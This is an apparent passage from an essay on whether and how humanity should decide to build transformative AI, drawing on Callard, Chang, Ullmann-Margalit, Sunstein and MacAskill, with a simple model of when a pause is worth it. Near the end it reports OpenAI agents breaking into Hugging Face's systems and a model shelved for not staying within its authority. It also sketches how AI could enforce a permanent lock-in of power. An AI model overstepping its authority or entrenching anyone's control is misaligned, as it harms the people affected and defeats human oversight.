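Callard objects that revelation for its own sake provides no way to value one discovery above another, and some discoveries are not worth making, even if they would teach people a great deal about themselves, as surviving a nuclear war would. This objection would apply to an enthusiast who argued for building AI because it would reveal more.

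Paul favours revelation partly because she wants people to choose authentically, a concern many people share. In a study by Oktar and Lombrozo that the encyclopedia describes, participants imagined choosing between a partner who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. They strongly favoured the one who felt right, and saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. This may be a good way to choose a partner, but a government should give its citizens a better reason for building transformative AI than that it felt right.

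### Working towards a half-understood value

In Callard's own account, the chooser has a direction. Daniel suspected that he was missing something in jazz and worked at learning to love it, which is an example of what she calls *aspiration*. She thinks even becoming a parent is less abrupt than it looks, because a couple who decide to have a child have often spent years thinking and learning about it.

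Humanity could aspire in a similar way. People today might suspect that they would use their time better if they did not have to earn a living, even if they do not know exactly how they would use it. They could work towards such a life and revise their idea of it as they went.

But aspiration requires the aspirant's own effort. If AI made people love leisure without any effort on their part, they would not have aspired to love it, even if the company that built the AI had planned the change. Most people whose values would change also have no such aspiration now, and those who do may aspire to incompatible things, such as being free from striving or being able to strive for more.

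Daniel could also learn from people who already loved jazz, but nobody has yet mastered living well with transformative AI. Callard can explain how it might be rational to pursue a value one does not yet fully grasp, but the value may still turn out not to be worth having. A recruit to a cult, for example, may sincerely aspire to the wisdom its leaders promise. Aspiration is therefore a better guide to how to build AI, slowly and with people able to change direction, than to whether to build it.

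### Creating a reason by committing

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two ways a choice can transform someone. The choice can lead to a later event that transforms them, as when a woman decides to have a child and the birth transforms her. Making the choice can also be the transformation itself. Suppose a student has good reasons to become a doctor and good reasons to become a musician, but these reasons do not settle which she should choose. Chang thinks the student can put her will behind medicine, which gives her an additional reason to choose it and makes her the kind of person for whom medicine is the right choice.

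Chang thinks the will strengthens reasons that already exist, whereas some other philosophers think it can create reasons from nothing. Both ideas are controversial. If wanting something hard enough could create a reason for it, people might seem able to justify almost anything. Chang limits this danger by holding that commitment can settle a choice only when the other reasons do not.

That limit makes the proposal hard to apply to AI. In the example of the three groups, building and not building tied at 6.6 when people living now had a weight of 0.4. Somebody who accepted that weight could break the tie by committing. But most people who disagree about AI think one side is right, or they disagree about the weight, so they do not see the reasons as balanced.

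Humanity also has no single will with which to commit to either option. A country can make something like a commitment when it declares independence and its people gradually come to identify with it, but those who opposed independence have not committed to anything. A collective commitment would also justify itself in a new way. If committing to build AI made building right, and committing to refuse made refusing right, humanity could not discover that it had committed to the wrong future.

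### Making the decision smaller

Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three senses of "rational": optimal, reasonable, and merely not mad. She argues that nobody can make an optimal choice when opting, but that people may still be able to make a reasonable one. They can try to break one large step into smaller, reversible ones. A professor who receives an offer from a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide whether to stay. By that time, the decision may no longer seem so big.

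This strategy makes such decisions easier by making the change less drastic and easier to reverse. The encyclopedia applies it to prison, where it would mean making life inside more like life outside and giving prisoners a real chance of parole. It also reports Jennifer Lackey's argument that life without parole prevents a court from considering how the prisoner later changes. A law that permanently fixed the powers of AI would have a similar fault, because people could not use what they learned after passing it.

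*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein 2023) treats small steps as one of several strategies for deciding how to decide, which also include following a rule and delegating to someone else. Sunstein thinks people should try to limit both the burden of making decisions and the harm from mistakes. Small, reversible steps suit people who lack reliable information and have good reason to fear unexpected harm. Common-law judges often work this way, resolving little beyond the case before them when they are unsure about the larger questions.

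Humanity is in much the same position with AI. It could try AI in a few towns before using it everywhere, limit what the systems may do without permission, and keep people trained to do the work themselves. Unlike the other proposals, this does not require people to share a curiosity, an aspiration or a commitment, because people with different values can agree to try something they can undo.

But Ullmann-Margalit admits that the strategy is not always available. A couple cannot have a child for a trial month, and nobody can recall every copy of a published AI model. Paul points out that even when a person can reverse a decision, the experience it led to can change her irreversibly. The professor's family can return home after their year abroad, but they cannot undo how the year changed them. Similarly, if a town gave every child an AI companion for ten years, it could take the companions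 away, but the children would already have grown up with them.

### When small steps add up

Breaking up a big decision can look just like drifting, because in both cases a society takes one modest step after another. But people who deliberately break up a decision remember that the steps are parts of something larger, and remain willing to stop.

Ullmann-Margalit cites research by Irving Janis and Leon Mann on people who end up locked into a career or marriage without ever having definitely decided on it. She also suspects that people sometimes avoid big decisions by deceiving themselves. They may ignore evidence that an apparently ordinary step leads somewhere irreversible, or persuade themselves that one option is inevitable. A company would come close to the first kind of self-deception if it treated each new model as a routine upgrade while expecting the whole series to transform society.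 People who say that superintelligence will come whatever anyone does may be deceiving themselves in the second way. They may be right that competition will bring it about, but if everyone believes them, nobody will try to prevent it.

Suppose people score 100 on a scale of how much they run their own lives, and each new use of AI lowers the score by 2. They would reject any single change that lowered it by 10 or more. After twenty changes their score is 60. No change was large enough for them to reject, although at the start they would have refused to go from 100 to 60 in one step.

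The obvious solution is to measure each change from the starting point as well as from the previous step. The fifth change would then bring the total loss to 10 and trigger a review. Sunstein distinguishes between a rule and a presumption. Here, a strict rule would require people to stop at 90, even if the loss came from something they had good reason to welcome. A presumption would allow further growth, but only if supporters of the next step could show that it was an improvement.

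Such reviews require preparation. Somebody has to record what people valued at the start and why, since they may later misremember it. Somebody also has to make sure the decision can still be reversed. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using AI has to keep paying to train radiologists every year, while a rival hospital can save that money. Small steps can protect a society from drifting only if it is willing to pay for these preparations, and competition makes that harder.

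### What a pause for evidence is worth

A review takes time, during which people forgo whatever benefits the next step would have brought. A simple model shows when this is worthwhile.

Suppose that building transformative AI is irreversible and would change human values. Building it is worth +10 if the change is growth and −10 if it is corruption, and refusing is worth 0. If growth and corruption are equally likely, building now also has an expected value of 0. Humanity could instead wait for a verdict that is right with probability *q*, and build only if the verdict is growth. Waiting subtracts 2 from the value of the outcome, whether or not humanity then builds.

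There is then a probability of 0.5 × *q* that humanity builds and gains 10, and a probability of 0.5 × (1 − *q*) that it builds and loses 10. The expected value of waiting is

5q − 5(1 − q) − 2 = 5(2q − 1) − 2

Waiting has positive value only if *q*, the probability that the verdict is right, is above 0.7. A verdict that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth 1, and a perfect verdict makes it worth 3. If nobody investigates anything during the delay, the verdict is right only half the time and waiting is worth −2.

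Waiting becomes harder to justify as people grow more confident in either direction:

| Chance that the change would be growth | Best choice without waiting | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuse (worth 0) | Never better |
| 40% | Refuse (worth 0) | 0.8 |
| 50% | Either (worth 0) | 0.7 |
| 60% | Build (worth 2) | 0.8 |
| 80% | Build (worth 6) | Never better |

The last row helps answer the worry that people who have waited once will always find a reason to wait again. If the chance of growth starts at 50% and a verdict with *q* = 0.8 is favourable, the chance rises to 80%. At that point, even a perfect second verdict would be only just worth waiting for.

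People who are convinced that the danger is greater have a strong reason not to build now, but they may do better to refuse outright than to wait for an unreliable verdict. If corruption would be worth −30 instead of −10 and the odds are even, building now is worth −10. Waiting is worth 20*q* − 17, so it is better than refusing only if *q* is above 0.85.

The model assumes that a right verdict exists, and people who use different standards may dispute that assumption. Delay can improve *q* most where these people agree on what would count as evidence. During a delay, researchers could find out whether AI systems deceive their users, whether people in the first towns to adopt them can still leave, and whether companies correct the faults that outsiders report. However long the delay, nobody would learn from it what it is like to grow up with transformative AI.

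### Whether the judges stay the same

People would presumably use weaker AI while they waited, and it might change the values of whoever had to give the verdict. Suppose there is a probability *d* that this happens and that the changed judges would call any further change growth. They would then approve good and bad changes alike, so their verdict would contain no information. The value of waiting falls to

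5(1 − d)(2q − 1) − 2

If unchanged judges would be right 90% of the time, waiting is worthwhile only if *d* is below 50%. If they would be right 80% of the time, *d* has to be below about 33%. The same formula applies if the judges come to reject every change, as people might after decades of comfortable delay.

The judges could write down beforehand what evidence would persuade them to build and what would persuade them not to. Later judges who wanted to ignore these conditions would at least have to explain why. But nobody can prevent the judges from changing, and it would be a mistake to try, because they may learn something during the delay that makes their original conditions look foolish. Such a change should improve the verdict, so only corruption belongs in *d*. To estimate *d*, people would have to tell corruption from growth, but they were delaying in order to learn how to do that.

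They can reduce the problem by keeping the delay short relative to how fast AI changes people, and by using much of it to study the effects of existing systems. Waiting thirty years would not help if everyone used increasingly powerful AI companions in the meantime, because the companions would change people during the delay.

### Lock-in and temporary commitments

Delay is valuable because it preserves options, so it would be useless if somebody closed them in the meantime. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures*, proposes delaying events that could force civilization onto a single path.

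Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the same series, uses a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if one country came to dominate all the others, that could rule out many possible futures even if the country's laws kept changing for centuries.

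The essay explains how AI could make values last much longer than any past ruler could. A government could train an AI to understand and enforce its constitution, and give the AI control of robotic police and soldiers. It could keep copies of the AI in many places and occasionally consult the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Citizens could always ask the interpreter that the constitution's writers chose, whereas Americans have to argue about what James Madison meant by theirs. The government could also design new generations to approve of the arrangement, so it might not need to spy on them.

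A group would not need all this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. Their hold on power has grown from ten years to seventy and is still growing. Forethought calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. So a step can be irreversible in practice well before anyone has the means to make it permanent. People reviewing small steps should therefore check whether any step would give anybody the power to prevent the next review.

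The same process might work in humanity's favour. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one. For example, governments that could agree on only a two-year delay might use it to set up the inspections and build the trust needed for a five-year one.

MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments, with new laws and institutions expiring unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a letter to Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should therefore expire after 19 years. MacAskill thinks the idea is particularly useful for questions that people are not yet wise enough to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems. Because AI might bring a century of change in a few years, he suggests that a law could also expire after computers have done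 a certain amount of work.

His main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the project with the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that governments have so far been less involved in developing advanced AI than they were in developing satellites. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which may give them more influence over the terms.

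One weakness of temporary arrangements, which MacAskill acknowledges, is that rivals may spend enormous resources on getting into a strong position before the renewal. Lock-in escape velocity suggests another weakness, which is that a body with control of powerful AI for ten years could use that time to make sure nobody could take it back. An expiry date is of little use unless somebody outside that body can enforce it.

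Engineers can also plan for values to change. In *Design for value change* (2021), van de Poel suggests making technologies adaptable, flexible and robust. Schools could retrain an adaptable AI tutor if their values changed. A flexible one could already serve schools with different aims, and a robust one would remain acceptable under a wide range of values. Designing this way would have helped the wearers of Google Glass and the people around them, whose idea of privacy its designers had not foreseen. But if a perfectly adaptable system corrupted its users' values, it would then adapt to the corrupted values. Developers would have to combine adaptability with some fixed protections, such as a ban on deceiving users, and those protections would also need occasional review.

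### The pauses and staged releases of 2026

AI developers also delayed some training and releases in 2026. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

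Developers also released models in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

These were small steps of roughly the kind Ullmann-Margalit recommends, but the companies took them to improve security and control. A few weeks may be enough to repair a faulty safeguard, but not to find out whether a model changes what its users care about. Hackenburg and colleagues took months to follow up even a single conversation. OpenAI planned to extend Astra from its first customers to paying ChatGPT users within days. A developer would have to run each stage for years to detect a lasting change in values.

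No company is likely to slow down alone. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. MacAskill agrees that competition is a serious obstacle to slowing down and adds that laws against improving software would be hard to enforce.

He is more hopeful about governments. An economy that doubled in size every six months would alarm the leaders of the United States and China, so both might want to slow down. Each would probably notice if the other sped up, and they would face the choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The United States could begin by limiting how many power stations it built each year and see whether China did the same. A country with a long lead could also pause without falling behind, but MacAskill warns that such a lead might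 allow a few people to take control of everything, which is the kind of lock-in the pause was meant to prevent.

### The price of delay

The penalty for waiting was 2 in the model, and the conclusion is very sensitive to that number. If the penalty were 5 or more, even a perfect verdict would not be worth waiting for.

Some people think slowing AI down would do great harm. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he compared to murder. President Trump stresses national strength and has vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in September 2026.

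Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people who already exist. Under many assumptions, he finds that the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

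His conclusion depends on whose interests count. A woman of seventy with heart disease may lose her only chance of a cure if humanity waits twenty years, while her great-grandchildren would lose little by the wait and might be spared a terrible mistake. Present and later people therefore have different reasons to care about timing, even if they agree about what a good future looks like. Present people may be in more of a hurry, although in the example of the three groups they preferred not to build.

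While they wait, governments could let some kinds of AI go ahead so that people miss out on fewer benefits. Systems that search for new drugs might save many lives without acting as companions or running government ministries. Whether this would work depends on how far developers can separate the useful abilities from the transformative ones, and they currently get many of both from the same general-purpose models.
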